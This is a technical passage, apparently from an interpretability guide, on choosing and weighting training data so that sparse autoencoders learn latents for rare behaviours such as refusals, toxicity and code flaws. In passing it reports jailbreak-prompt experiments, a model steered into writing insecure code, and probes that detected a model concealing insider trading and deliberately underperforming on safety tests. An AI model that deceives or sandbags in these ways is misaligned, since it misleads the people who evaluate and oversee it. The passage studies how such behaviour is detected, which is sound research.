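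This pattern could arise because the model itself represents toxicity differently in distant languages, or because the dictionary learned too few latents for languages that are rare in its training data. The Qwen team trained the dictionary on its own pretraining data and does not report what share is code or each language, so the results cannot separate the two explanations.

Some latents are clearly specific to one language. When a Qwen3 model mixed Chinese into an English answer, researchers ranked the latents by their strength on that answer and found one for Chinese. Suppressing it removed the Chinese text. Strengthening a different latent made the model continue a modern Chinese story in a classical style. These latents were learned from general pretraining text, so capturing a major language does not seem to require a special corpus.

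Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, tested transfer between languages more directly. They used the *Gemma Scope* dictionaries without retraining and recorded which latents were active in each text. They then trained simple toxicity classifiers on these records, using either English texts or texts in the test language. The table shows F1 scores for Gemma 2 9B. Its last column is calculated from their overlap score, which is the number of latents that two top-20 lists share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.

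| Test language | Classifier trained on English | Classifier trained on the test language | Top-20 latents shared with English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.89 | 0.97 | about 8 |
| Spanish | 0.77 | 0.93 | about 7 |
| German | 0.71 | 0.95 | about 4 |
| Chinese | 0.59 | 0.86 | about 2 |

The dictionaries therefore had latents that could detect toxicity in all four languages, although their training text was mostly English. The most useful latents in English were often not the most useful in the other languages. Someone looking for a behavior in Chinese text should use Chinese examples to choose latents before concluding that the dictionary doesn't cover it.

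Language is probably not the only reason for the drop, since translating the texts into English barely changed the scores. For Chinese, for example, the score was 0.593 with translation and 0.592 without. Translation may have softened some of the toxic wording, however. The collections may also differ in their topics or in what their annotators considered toxic.

A small experiment on refusals suggests that a latent can predict a behavior in one language and its absence in another. A researcher took 200 entries from JailbreakBench, a public test set, each with a plain prompt and a jailbreak version, and had GPT-4o-mini translate them into Japanese, Dutch and Spanish. The chat version of Gemma 2 2B wrote a 30-token reply to each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether the reply was a refusal. The researcher then tested which of a dictionary's roughly 16,000 latents activated more strongly when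 the model refused. One latent predicted refusal in English (standardized coefficient +0.98) but non-refusal in Japanese (−0.79). Most of the dozens of latents that correlated with refusal in English lost their predictive power in the other languages.

Chance could produce much of this result. If 10,000 latents were active often enough to test, about 500 would pass a 5% significance test in English even if none had anything to do with refusal. Most of those correlations would weaken in any new sample, including a new English one. The reversed latent had a p-value of 0.014 in English, which is weak evidence for one candidate among thousands. Its correlation in Japanese was statistically stronger, but the researcher also picked this example from many. Testing the selected latents on a second set of English prompts would show how much of the weakening is due to language.

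The labels may also be wrong. A Japanese refusal may begin with a polite preamble, so a 30-token reply could end before the model declines. Nobody checked the translations, and the reversed latent is at layer 12 in one passage of the write-up and at the final layer in another. The researcher chose Japanese, Dutch and Spanish, which are not rare languages, because such a small model gives no reliable signal in rare ones. The experiment is a good reason to test any refusal latent on refusals in the target language, but it is weak evidence that such latents reverse. A later section covers a related test, in which Anthropic ran its bioweapons classifiers on translated and encoded prompts.

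### Code

There is less evidence about code. Lieberum and colleagues report scores on parts of the Pile but do not discuss any result for code. The Qwen team compared which latents were active at the last token of problems from different benchmarks and found that three code benchmarks, EvalPlus, MBPP and MultiPL-E, formed a tight cluster. This could mean that the dictionary has a set of latents for programming, but the three benchmarks also share many problems, because EvalPlus extends MBPP and another older benchmark, and MultiPL-E translates both into other programming languages.

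General pretraining text seems to be enough to capture common elements of code. Published descriptions of *Gemma Scope* latents include function definitions, assignments, array handling and the statements that open and close files. But these descriptions need checking, because Gallifant and colleagues found many latents with code-related descriptions among the most useful for predicting whether the chat version of Gemma 2 9B would answer factual questions correctly, a task unrelated to programming. Either the descriptions are inaccurate or the classifier relied on an incidental cue.

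A large enough dictionary trained on general text can also learn latents for rarer concepts in code. Templeton and colleagues found a latent in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active on bugs in several programming languages but not on the same kind of typo in ordinary prose. Strengthening it made the model predict an error message for correct code. Strengthening another latent, for security vulnerabilities, made the model write unsafe code. These dictionaries had at least a million latents, so a small project may not get the same result.

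Studies of code usually start from general dictionaries too. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), for example, uses *Gemma Scope*. Anthropic's stage-wise experiment on a model that inserted security flaws produced the closest thing to a dictionary trained for vulnerabilities, but it compared model versions, so it does not show how much code a new dictionary needs. A useful test would train one dictionary on general text and another with added code, then compare their latents on bugs from projects absent from both training sets.

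Vulnerabilities are harder to isolate than syntax because a flaw is often an omission, such as a missing check on input length. If the added code contains only flawed examples, a dictionary may learn a latent for commonly misused functions instead of the flaw. Pairs of the same function with and without the flaw are more informative for both training and testing. A public dictionary failed completely on a version of Gemma 2B fine-tuned on Python, so a model specialized in code may need a new dictionary regardless of the training mix.

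### A token budget for 20 languages

By the rule of thumb from Sonnet's dictionaries, in a run of 1 billion tokens for a dictionary with 50,000 live latents, a concept would have an even chance of getting its own latent if it appeared on one token in 50,000 of the mix, or 20,000 times. The table shows one way to divide the mix and how often a concept found in only one part must appear there to have the same chance.

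| Part of the mix | Tokens | Required frequency, one latent for all languages | Required frequency, one latent per language |
|---|---|---|---|
| General English text | 500 million | 1 in 25,000 | 1 in 25,000 |
| General text in 20 other languages | 300 million | 1 in 15,000 | 1 in 750 |
| Conversations in those languages | 100 million | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 250 |
| Code | 100 million | 1 in 5,000 | not applicable |

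If the model shares the concept of a harmful request across all 20 languages, the dictionary can use one latent for it, and one conversation in ten must contain such a request, assuming conversations average 500 tokens. If the dictionary needs a separate latent for each language, the data must contain 20 times as many harmful requests, or two in every conversation.

Short prompts would solve this with few tokens. At 25 tokens each, 20,000 harmful requests take up 500,000 tokens, so 20 languages would need 10 million, or 1% of the mix. The difficulty is finding 400,000 different requests, many of them in languages with no public collections. If the model shares the concept across languages, 1,000 requests per language would be enough. Computing the refusal direction separately in several languages, using translations of the same requests, is therefore worth doing before collecting any data.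 Directions with a high cosine similarity suggest that one latent could cover all of those languages.

Equal shares make sense when the project needs all 20 languages. For a project about one language, giving it all 300 million tokens lowers the required frequency from one in 750 to one in 15,000. Equal token counts also give unequal amounts of text, because tokenizers split some scripts into many more pieces. If Tibetan needs three times as many tokens as English for the same passage, 15 million Tibetan tokens contain as much text as 5 million English tokens, and each concept appears a third as often per token.

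For code, changing which examples are included usually disrupts the training mix less than increasing code's share of it. Suppose an average function has 200 tokens and one function in 100 has a particular flaw. The flaw appears once in 20,000 tokens of code, a quarter as often as this budget requires. Raising code from 10% to 40% of the mix would fix this, but so would raising the proportion of flawed functions from 1% to 4%, which leaves the rest of the mix unchanged.

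## Text generated by the model itself

People or other models wrote nearly all the web pages, chat logs and red-team prompts that researchers use to train dictionaries. They can instead have the model under study write the text. The main argument for this is that text from other sources may put the model in states it would not reach when writing its own text.

A model computes activations for any text, including a proof beyond its ability or a reply it would never give. A sparse autoencoder trained on such text must reconstruct these activations, and may use some of its latents for patterns in the text that correspond to no concept in the model. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, call such latents "fake features". They base their case partly on *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). A transformer with random weights has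 learned no concepts, so if latents trained on its activations look as meaningful as those from a trained model, the apparent meaning probably comes from the text.

*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that chat models recognize their own generations. A model's next-token predictions become less certain when someone else starts its reply with words that differ from what it was about to write. This supports having the model write its own responses, as McDougall and colleagues did for *Gemma Scope 2*.

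The argument is weaker for the rest of the input. Much of the text that chat models process is users' questions, documents and tool output, so the states it produces are part of the models' normal operation. A latent that is active only on users' questions can still describe the model well.

### The FaithfulSAE experiment

Cho and colleagues gave each model only the start-of-text token and let it continue, producing about 100 million tokens for most models. They used this text to train TopK dictionaries with 12,288 to 18,432 latents on one layer, usually about three quarters of the way through the model. They trained other dictionaries with the same settings on outside text. They trained each dictionary twice, changing only the random seed, because they expected unfamiliar text to make the learned latents less consistent.

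Their main score, the shared-feature ratio, is the share of latents with a counterpart in the other run. They matched latents as Paulo and Belrose did but compared only the decoder directions, which is a more lenient test.

The first comparison used two Pythia base models and three collections of instructions, which should be unfamiliar to base models.

| Dictionary trained on | Shared latents, Pythia 1.4B | Shared latents, Pythia 2.8B |
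|---|---|---|
| The model's own text | 71.5% | 29.1% |
| The other Pythia model's text | 68.9% | 22.9% |
| Alpaca | 71.4% | 22.3% |
| Open-Instruct | 71.3% | 22.1% |
| FLAN | 61.1% | 12.8% |

The model's own text came first in both columns, but for the smaller model it beat Alpaca by about 10 latents out of 14,336. The smaller model also did worse on the larger one's text than on Alpaca. Both Pythia models learned from the same corpus, so unfamiliarity alone does not explain the worse result.

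Against web text, the advantage disappeared.

| Model | Own text | The Pile | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 52.6% | 54.1% | 52.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 55.2% | 57.8% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 38.8% | 38.9% | 42.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.4% | 22.2% | 22.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.1% | 10.7% | 9.4% |

Cho and colleagues suggest that web text is varied enough to cover what these models know, and that it is familiar to them because they were pretrained on similar pages. The generated text was less varied. For example, the first tokens of Gemma's samples covered only 0.4% of its vocabulary. Cho and colleagues propose choosing the first token uniformly at random from the vocabulary, or sampling at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common.

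Dictionaries trained on the model's own text did better on other scores, though mostly by small margins. Cho and colleagues trained probes on the reconstructed activations for three tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews, doing the same for Yelp reviews, and deciding whether a sentence is grammatical. These dictionaries were best in 12 of 18 cases. Eleven of those wins were by less than one percentage point, while the largest loss, on film reviews with Gemma, was 6.7 points. In reconstruction tests on five kinds of text, they were clearly better than dictionaries trained on FineWeb and about as good as those trained on the Pile.

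The fake-feature ratio is the share of latents that are active on more than 10% of randomly generated token sequences. It was below 1% everywhere, and it was lower after training on the model's own text in five of seven models, all except the two Pythia models. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 68 of 16,384 latents counted as fake after training on its own text, compared with 88 for the Pile and 90 for FineWeb. The ratio mostly detects latents that are active on almost anything. A latent for a web-page pattern that means nothing to the model would rarely be active on random tokens, so the ratio misses many of the latents the argument is about.

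Cho and colleagues did not use chat models or examine individual latents, so their experiment gives no direct evidence about refusals.

### Unprompted samples, prompted responses and other models' replies

Unprompted samples contain what a model writes most readily, which is only part of what it knows. For *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) generated 256,000 texts from 16 chat models, using neutral openings such as "Actually," without the chat format. More than half of the output from OpenAI's GPT-OSS models was about programming or mathematics, and less than 0.2% was about law, although these models do not necessarily do worse than others on law benchmarks. A sparse autoencoder trained on such samples would get few examples of legal concepts that the model can use when asked. The samples also contain few requests, so the model has little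 to refuse.

Even one round of sampling seems to lose something that real text has. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained two models for five rounds, each time on text that the previous version had written, and trained matched copies on real text. By the end, perplexity on real text (a measure of how badly a model predicts it) was 2.13 times that of the matched copy for Pythia 160M and 1.46 times for Gemma 2 2B. Earlier researchers attributed this kind of decline to a gradual loss of rare material. A corpus with less rare material is a poor source for rare behaviors, although the decline itself is not a concern here because training a dictionary does not change the model.

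The model can also get stuck repeating a phrase. This happened in 6.8% of Kwon and Zou's samples, usually until the model reached the limit of 4,096 tokens. For the Qwen models the share was 10.3%, and the repetition began after about 6,300 characters on average. At four characters per token, a sample that repeats up to the limit contains about 2,500 repeated tokens, which amounts to at least 6% of all the tokens Qwen generated. Phrases this common could easily take up latents. Kwon and Zou cut a text at the first repetition if a phrase of at least 10 characters occurred five or more times in a row and the repeated part made up at least 5% of the text.

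Responses to collected prompts are a better source for assistant behavior because the model replies in its normal chat format. To measure how often a model gives harmful responses, the interpretability company Goodfire generated 100 responses to each of 120 prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M (*Probe-Based Data Attribution*). In robotics, *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) trains dictionaries on 50 attempts by the model at each task.

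Prompted responses can only contain behaviors that the prompts bring out, and repeating a prompt adds little variety. When Kwon and Zou asked each of 14 models 50 times for a metaphor about time, using the usual chat format, most answers compared time to a river or a weaver. The metaphors were much more varied without the chat format, but a researcher studying chat behavior needs that format. Collecting more prompts is therefore better than sampling more responses to each.

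Chat logs written by other models are cheap and cover many subjects, but they don't show the studied model's decisions. If the other model complied with a request that the studied model would refuse, the activations come from the studied model reading a compliant reply instead of refusing. The logs should still work for concepts active before the reply begins, as the 2024 refusal experiment on Qwen suggests.

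### The cost of waiting for a rare response

Generated text does not make a rare behavior more common, because sampling reproduces the model's own frequencies. If a response has probability $p$, collecting $k$ examples takes $k/p$ samples on average. For 1,000 examples of a response that the model gives once in a million samples, that is

$$\frac{1{,}000}{10^{-6}} = 1 \text{ billion samples}$$

One billion responses of 250 tokens each contain 250 billion tokens, almost twice as many as OpenAI used to train its GPT-4o dictionary. If one GPU produces 10,000 tokens per second from a small model, generating them takes about 290 days. A larger model would take longer. If the behavior is recognizable from the first words, as many refusals are, the researcher can stop each response after 30 tokens and finish in about 35 days.

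Finding examples of a rare behavior is also difficult. If a billion responses include 1,000 real examples, a classifier that wrongly flags one ordinary response in 1,000 would flag about a million ordinary responses along with the real examples. A slower, more accurate check would then have to sort through the flagged responses.

Training on the whole corpus would not help, however large it is. If the behavior occupies one token in each response that contains it, its frequency is one in 250 million tokens. By the rule of thumb from Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionaries, a dictionary would need about 250 million live latents to have an even chance of including one for the behavior. The researcher has to extract the examples and give them a larger share of the training mix.

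### Choosing prompts that bring out the behavior

The rate of one in a million is an average over prompts, and a few prompts may account for most of it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces the behavior. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 has an elicitation probability of 1% and the others never produce the behavior. The average is still one in a million, but sampling only from the prompts that produce the behavior takes 10,000 times less compute per example. The table uses the same assumptions about length and speed as before.

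| Chance per response | Responses needed for 1,000 examples | Tokens | Time on one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 1 billion | 250 billion | 290 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 million | 2.5 billion | 2.9 days |
| 1 in 100 | 100,000 | 25 million | 42 minutes |

The researcher still has to find the productive prompts. Sampling 100 responses to each of 10,000 prompts, a million in total, would find about one. Jones and colleagues reduced the computation in most of their experiments by choosing a specific output and computing its probability directly from the model's token probabilities, which takes one pass through the model per prompt. For refusals, the output could be a typical opening such as "I cannot help with". But this probability has to be checked against complete replies, because Kazei found that only about a third of forced refusal openings led to a refusal.

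A small pilot can also show whether a larger search is worthwhile. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that one prompt in $n$ exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that, for large $n$, it approximately follows

$$-\ln Q(n) = C\,n^{-\alpha}$$

where $C$ and $\alpha$ are constants that they fitted to the ten highest values in the pilot. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts therefore multiplies $-\ln Q$ by the same factor. For example, if $Q(100)$ is 0.0001 and $Q(1{,}000)$ is 0.001, then $-\ln Q$ falls from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75. Two more such steps give 3.9, so the best of 100,000 prompts should have an elicitation probability of about 2%. When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the highest value among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of 10 of the true value. The forecast assumes that the additional prompts come from the same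 source as the pilot. It also says nothing about variety, and 1,000 responses to the single best prompt would mostly teach the dictionary about that prompt.

The search for productive prompts can also be automated. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion in models with one to four layers. Measuring the true probabilities took about 4.3 billion random inputs per model and input type. Their importance sampling methods drew inputs from a distribution $q$ that favored the rare output, then corrected the estimate by weighting each input by $p(\mathbf{z})/q(\mathbf{z})$, the ratio of its original probability to its new one. With only 65,536 model runs, these methods gave much better estimates than random sampling could. Someone training a sparse autoencoder wants the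 rare examples themselves, so they can leave out the weights, which would restore the original frequency. But Wu and Hilton's inputs were strings of independently drawn tokens, most of which were meaningless as text. A search that produces similar strings would put the model in the unnatural states that self-generated text was meant to avoid.

Asking the model to show the behavior is easier still, but the result may be an imitation. A model told to act deceptively may represent playing a role or following an instruction, and a dictionary could learn a latent for that instead of for deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* reports that the instructions used to produce the training examples explain 70% of the variation in a deception probe's performance. However, in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, probes trained on instructed or role-played deception also worked when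 Llama 3.3 70B concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety tests, with AUCs between 0.96 and 0.999. Imitated and real deception therefore seem to share some of their representation, at least in that model. Removing the instruction before collecting activations does not solve the problem, because the model then reads a reply that it probably would not have written without the instruction. The same concern applies to synthetic text written to order.

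Selected prompts can also cover too few topics. *Less is Enough* (2026) describes a way to check for this with an existing dictionary. The method lists the relevant latents that are active on a reference collection but not on the generated text, then generates more text to activate them. For refusals, the missing latents might show that every example concerns drugs or weapons. The method cannot find a concept that has no latent in the existing dictionary, so it is better at finding missing topics than the rare behavior itself.

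Plain sampling can still supply a small test set. Collecting twenty natural examples of the one-in-a-million response would take 20 million samples, or about 17 hours on the same GPU if each sample stops after 30 tokens. A latent learned from prompted examples should also be active on these natural ones.

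## Retrieving rare examples and weighting them in the loss

A researcher who already has a few examples of a rare behavior can use them to search existing text for more. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, turned this into a recipe for what they call specialized sparse autoencoders:

1. Collect a small seed set on the subject.
2. Search a large corpus, ideally the model's own pretraining text, for passages that resemble the seed.
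3. Take a dictionary already trained on general text and fine-tune it on the retrieved passages.

They also tested a different loss for the third step, which gives more weight to badly reconstructed examples.

Retrieval works by raising a concept's frequency in the training data. In the physics experiment, the search kept 13.9 million tokens of OpenWebText, which has over 40 gigabytes of text, or roughly 10 billion tokens. A concept found on one token in 10 million appears about 1,000 times in that corpus. If the search finds every occurrence, the concept is on about one in 14,000 of the retrieved tokens. By the rule of thumb from Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionaries, a dictionary then needs 14,000 live latents to have an even chance of learning the concept. If the search finds only one occurrence in ten, the dictionary needs 140,000.

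### Three ways to search a corpus

The simplest method, BM25, ranks passages by the words they share with the seed. It gives more weight to words that are rare in the corpus, adds less for each repetition of a word, and lowers the scores of long passages because they contain more words of every kind. A seed about black holes will retrieve passages with the word "accretion" but may miss a passage that explains the same process in plainer language.

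Dense retrieval uses a second model to turn each passage into a vector and ranks passages by their cosine similarity to the seed. Muhamed and colleagues used Contriever, which can match passages that have no words in common.

Neither method uses the activations of the model under study. TracIn does, because it compares gradients of the dictionary's own loss:

$$\text{score}(z, z') = \nabla L(z) \cdot \nabla L(z')$$

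Here $z$ is a candidate passage, $z'$ is the seed, and the gradients are with respect to the dictionary's weights. A training step on $z$ with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights by $-\eta\,\nabla L(z)$, so it changes the loss on the seed by about $-\eta$ times the score. Training on a high-scoring candidate should therefore lower the dictionary's loss on the seed. Computing a gradient for every passage in a large corpus takes a lot of compute, so Muhamed and colleagues first cut the corpus to 1% with one of the other methods and then reranked the remaining passages.

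All three methods can find only what the corpus contains, so someone who wants a refusal latent would do better to search chat logs or the model's own rollouts than web pages. The choice of method may also matter more for refusals than for physics, because word matching on a seed set of refusals could return any text with apologies in it, and an embedding model might return text about drugs or weapons.

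### Physics papers and toxic text

The physics seed was 9,200 tokens of arXiv papers. The dictionary, originally trained on OpenWebText, had 16,384 latents for the 13th of the 18 layers of the first-generation Gemma 2B. Muhamed and colleagues fine-tuned it for 1,000 steps with batches of 4,096 tokens, enough to use about 4 million of the 13.9 million retrieved tokens. As a control, they fine-tuned the same dictionary on unselected OpenWebText, so extra training alone cannot explain the differences.

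They then put each dictionary's reconstruction into the model and measured perplexity at L0 values from 60 to 140. One test used 4.8 million tokens of other physics papers. The other used 700,000 tokens of physics questions and instructions, to check whether a dictionary had learned physics or only the style of physics papers.

On the papers, the two reranked selections did about equally well, slightly better than dense retrieval alone. BM25 alone came next, and unselected text was worst. On the instruction data, BM25 alone did much worse, while dense retrieval still worked well. A second experiment used 4,072 tokens of toxic text to retrieve another 5.25 million. Dense retrieval with reranking was again best, but only marginally better than dense retrieval alone, so dense retrieval alone is a sensible default for a small project.

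Training repeatedly on the seed improved the scores on physics papers and worsened them on the instruction data. A run of 1,000 batches would go through a 9,200-token seed about 445 times, so the dictionary could easily learn the seed's particular sentences and layout. Using the seed only as a search query avoids this.

Muhamed and colleagues also estimated how many rare tokens the latents covered. They used the logit lens, which multiplies a latent's direction by the model's output matrix to show which next tokens the latent makes more likely. They counted a token as covered if it was among the top ten for at least one latent. Latents trained on text chosen by dense retrieval covered a much larger share of the rare tokens than latents trained on unselected text, and many of the additional tokens were physics terms. This evidence is indirect, because a latent that makes "boson" more likely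 as the next word may not be active everywhere the model represents bosons. Neither coverage nor perplexity shows whether a concept chosen in advance got its own latent.

### What the 12.5-point gain measures

The paper's best-known result comes from Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies. Muhamed and colleagues trained a classifier on the activations of Pythia 70M, a very small model, to tell professors from nurses. All the professors in its training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender. They tested it on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among these four groups.

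To repair the classifier, they used SHIFT, a method that finds the latents that influence the classifier's decision and switches off those that carry gender information. They compared general dictionaries with ones fine-tuned on 8 million tokens retrieved using only five biographies. In some runs, they also retrained the classifier on the original biased data after switching off the latents.

| Method | Accuracy on profession | Worst-group accuracy |
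|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 24.4% |
| General dictionaries | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| Specialized dictionaries | 90.2% | 88.5% |
| General dictionaries, classifier retrained | 93.1% | 89.0% |
| Specialized dictionaries, classifier retrained | 93.4% | 89.5% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 91.9% |

The gain of 12.5 percentage points, from 76.0% to 88.5%, measures how well the latents let someone remove gender from a classifier without making it worse at identifying professions. Retraining the classifier, which takes little compute, reduces the gain to half a point. Gender and nursing are common subjects in ordinary text, so the experiment provides little evidence about concepts that a general dictionary would lack.

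The set-up favors good results for both kinds of dictionary, because Muhamed and colleagues chose the gender latents by their effect on the balanced data, which a user of SHIFT would normally not have. The comparison also lacks the control from the physics experiment. The general dictionaries got no additional training, so some of the gain could come from training on 8 million more tokens of any kind.

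A harsher test used only 4,096 of the general dictionaries' 32,768 latents. Worst-group accuracy fell to 48.6%, and fine-tuning on the retrieved text raised it to 78.8%. Further training on any text would probably repair a truncated dictionary somewhat, so this test also needs a control fine-tuned on unselected text.

### The tilted loss

Even within the retrieved text, some concepts are much rarer than others, and the usual loss is an average that common ones dominate. Muhamed and colleagues replaced the average with a tilted loss:

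$$\tilde{L}(t) = \frac{1}{t} \ln\left(\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{t L_i}\right)$$

$L_i$ is the ordinary loss on example $i$ in a batch of $N$, including the sparsity penalty, and $t$ is the tilt. As $t$ approaches 0, the formula gives the ordinary average. As $t$ grows, it approaches the largest loss in the batch. Its gradient is a weighted average of the gradients for the individual examples, with weights

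$$w_i = \frac{e^{t L_i}}{\sum_j e^{t L_j}}$$

Take a batch of four examples, three with a loss of 1 and one badly reconstructed example with a loss of 5.

| Tilt $t$ | Tilted loss | Weight of the bad example |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 2.00 | 25% |
| 0.1 | 2.16 | 33% |
| 1 | 3.67 | 95% |
| 10 | 4.86 | Over 99.99% |

The right value of $t$ depends on the scale of the loss, because multiplying every loss by 10 has the same effect on the weights as multiplying $t$ by 10. An example gets ten times the weight of another when its loss is higher by $2.3/t$. For a moderate tilt, one could therefore measure how much the loss typically varies between tokens and set $t$ to about 2.3 divided by that amount.

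Muhamed and colleagues used much stronger tilts, 500 and one billion. At 500, an example whose loss is 0.01 higher than another's gets about 150 times the weight, so a handful of tokens may determine each update. The exponentials can also overflow, but subtracting the largest loss in the batch before exponentiating prevents this. Muhamed and colleagues list numerical instability and slower convergence as drawbacks of the method.

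Dictionaries trained with dense retrieval and a tilt covered more rare tokens than those trained with dense retrieval alone, in both physics and toxic text. Perplexity stayed comparable only when L0 was between about 85 and 100 for physics and between 100 and 140 for toxic text. Outside those ranges the reconstructions were worse, and at low L0 many latents could become inactive. Raising λ when L0 was too high and lowering it when L0 was too low helped with both problems.

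Their clearest evidence on reconstruction error comes from an experiment on a 1-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The tilted loss lowered the largest errors and the errors on rare tokens, but slightly raised the average error. The dictionary had only 64 latents, with 16 active per token. Results from such a small, dense dictionary are weak evidence of how the loss would affect one with a million latents.

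### Recall, precision and outliers

A latent's recall for a concept is the share of the concept's occurrences on which it activates, and its precision is the share of its activations that fall on occurrences of the concept. If a rare concept occurs on ten tokens, a narrow latent that activates on four of them and nothing else has 100% precision and 40% recall. A broad latent that activates on nine of them and on 21 other tokens has 30% precision and 90% recall.

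Muhamed and colleagues argue that the tilted loss favors recall. Latents trained with it were active on more tokens than latents trained with the ordinary loss, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicted their activity more accurately from descriptions of them. A plausible reason is that the badly reconstructed tokens differ from batch to batch. With a limited number of latents, one that reduces the error somewhat on many kinds of difficult token lowers the largest loss more than one that fits a single kind exactly. Muhamed and colleagues therefore recommend the tilted loss for detecting rare events and the ordinary loss for precise control of a model. They inferred the trade-off from how often and how strongly latents activate, so a test on labeled examples of a rare concept would be a useful check.

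They also argue mathematically that the tilted loss gives a shorter total description of the data, which they associate with interpretability. They assume that the loss makes the latents much sparser on rare inputs and only slightly denser on common ones. In their example, the chance that a latent is active rises from 10% to 12% on 900 common inputs and falls from 50% to 10% on 100 rare ones, and they calculate that this shortens the description by 25 bits per latent. However, they use 0.031 bits for the increase in entropy from 10% to 12%, and the correct value is 0.060 (0.529 − 0.469). With that value, the description becomes about 1 bit longer per latent. The example therefore does not support their conclusion, although other numbers could.

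The larger practical problem is that the tilted loss gives more weight to any example with a high loss, whether or not it is a rare example of interest. A garbled web page, a corrupted file or an extreme activation can have a higher loss than any refusal. Suppose the batch of four contains a garbled page with a loss of 5, a refusal with a loss of 3 and two ordinary examples with a loss of 1. At a tilt of 1, the garbled page gets 85% of the weight and the refusal gets 12%, less than the 25% it would get in the ordinary average. At a tilt of 10, the refusal gets practically none. Researchers should therefore remove garbled, corrupted and extreme examples before tilting the loss, and check which tokens get the most weight.

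Engels and colleagues found that some tokens are difficult for every dictionary. Giving these tokens extra weight may bring little improvement. Conversely, if general latents for harm and apology already reconstruct a rare refusal well, its loss is low, so tilting reduces its weight and makes a dedicated latent less likely.

### Later dictionaries trained on one domain

Later work confirms that training on one subject improves reconstruction of text on that subject. *Resurrecting the Salmon* trained JumpReLU dictionaries from scratch on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers, with no general text and no retrieval, and compared them with *Gemma Scope* dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The medical dictionaries explained 15% to 20% more of the variance across the sparsity levels tested.

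They also had latents for specific medical concepts, such as infectious mononucleosis and the hair cells of the inner ear. The example latents from *Gemma Scope* were mostly for general words such as "often" and "get". Language models could predict both kinds of latent from their descriptions with F1 scores above 0.9, so a high interpretability score does not mean a latent is useful for medicine.

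A linear map from the activation also predicted the medical dictionaries' errors less well than *Gemma Scope*'s, which the paper interprets as a sign that the medical dictionaries had missed fewer concepts. However, the dictionary and linear map together left a larger share of the variance unexplained than they did for *Gemma Scope*. About 94% of the examples came from one collection of entrance-exam questions, so the medical dictionaries may be less accurate on clinical notes or medical conversations.

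Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) show the downside of specializing most clearly in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*. They trained a dictionary for Qwen 2.5 7B on educational web pages, then fine-tuned all of it on 1 billion tokens from one of three domains. The original dictionary explained 71.9% of the variance on general text.

| Domain | Variance explained on the domain, before | After fine-tuning | Variance explained on general text, after |
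|---|---|---|---|
| UN debates | 69.3% | 85.0% | 51.5% |
| Chemistry | 57.1% | 83.7% | 44.8% |
| Russian | 45.5% | 82.9% | 51.7% |

The fine-tuned dictionaries lost 20 to 27 points on general text and used more latents per token there. Muhamed and colleagues fine-tuned for far fewer steps, so their dictionaries may have lost less, but a researcher following their recipe should measure the drop. Comparing refusals with harmless requests requires a dictionary that handles both, and a latent that worked on ordinary conversations before fine-tuning may no longer work on them afterward.

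Boosting the original dictionary with a small second one kept the general score at 71.9% and reached 72% to 77% on the three domains. However, adding a second dictionary trained on fewer than 100 million tokens could lower explained variance on general text by up to 31%. Few rare behaviors have that much text available, and the 13.9 million tokens that Muhamed and colleagues retrieved would fall well short.

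Koriagin and colleagues also looked for evidence that the second dictionary had learned new concepts. For five of its chemistry latents, they listed the three most similar latents in the original dictionary. The three closest to the latent for oxygen in chemical contexts were about numerical thresholds, people's names and risk. This suggests that the original dictionary had no latent for that concept, but five selected examples cannot show how often the second dictionary adds new concepts.

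Better reconstruction may not mean better results on a task. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that dictionaries for fine-tuned models had a much lower L0 and lower reconstruction error on average than dictionaries for base models, but were far worse at detecting machine-generated text. The models differ as well as the dictionaries, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of specialization. It is still a reason to test a specialized dictionary on the behavior itself.

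### Other changes to the loss

Not every form of reweighting helps with rare concepts. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* proposes weighting the entries of the activation vector, while the tilted loss weights examples. It gives entries with higher variance more weight in the reconstruction error, treating high variance as a sign that an entry represents few concepts. On Pythia 160M, this raised the average interpretability score by 3.8 points over 12 layers. The gain is for latents in general, and a rare concept benefits only if it lies along heavily weighted entries. In models with massive activations, the method could give most of the weight to the few entries that produce them.

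Preventing or reviving dead latents is another option, since latents for rare concepts are among the easiest to lose. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* reports that resetting inactive latents and adding an auxiliary loss substantially improved several standard dictionaries, including on rare features. BeFOND, a different learning method, still had the highest F1 score on rare features. The paper compares complete training recipes with different target sparsities, so it is unclear how much of BeFOND's advantage comes from the learning method alone.

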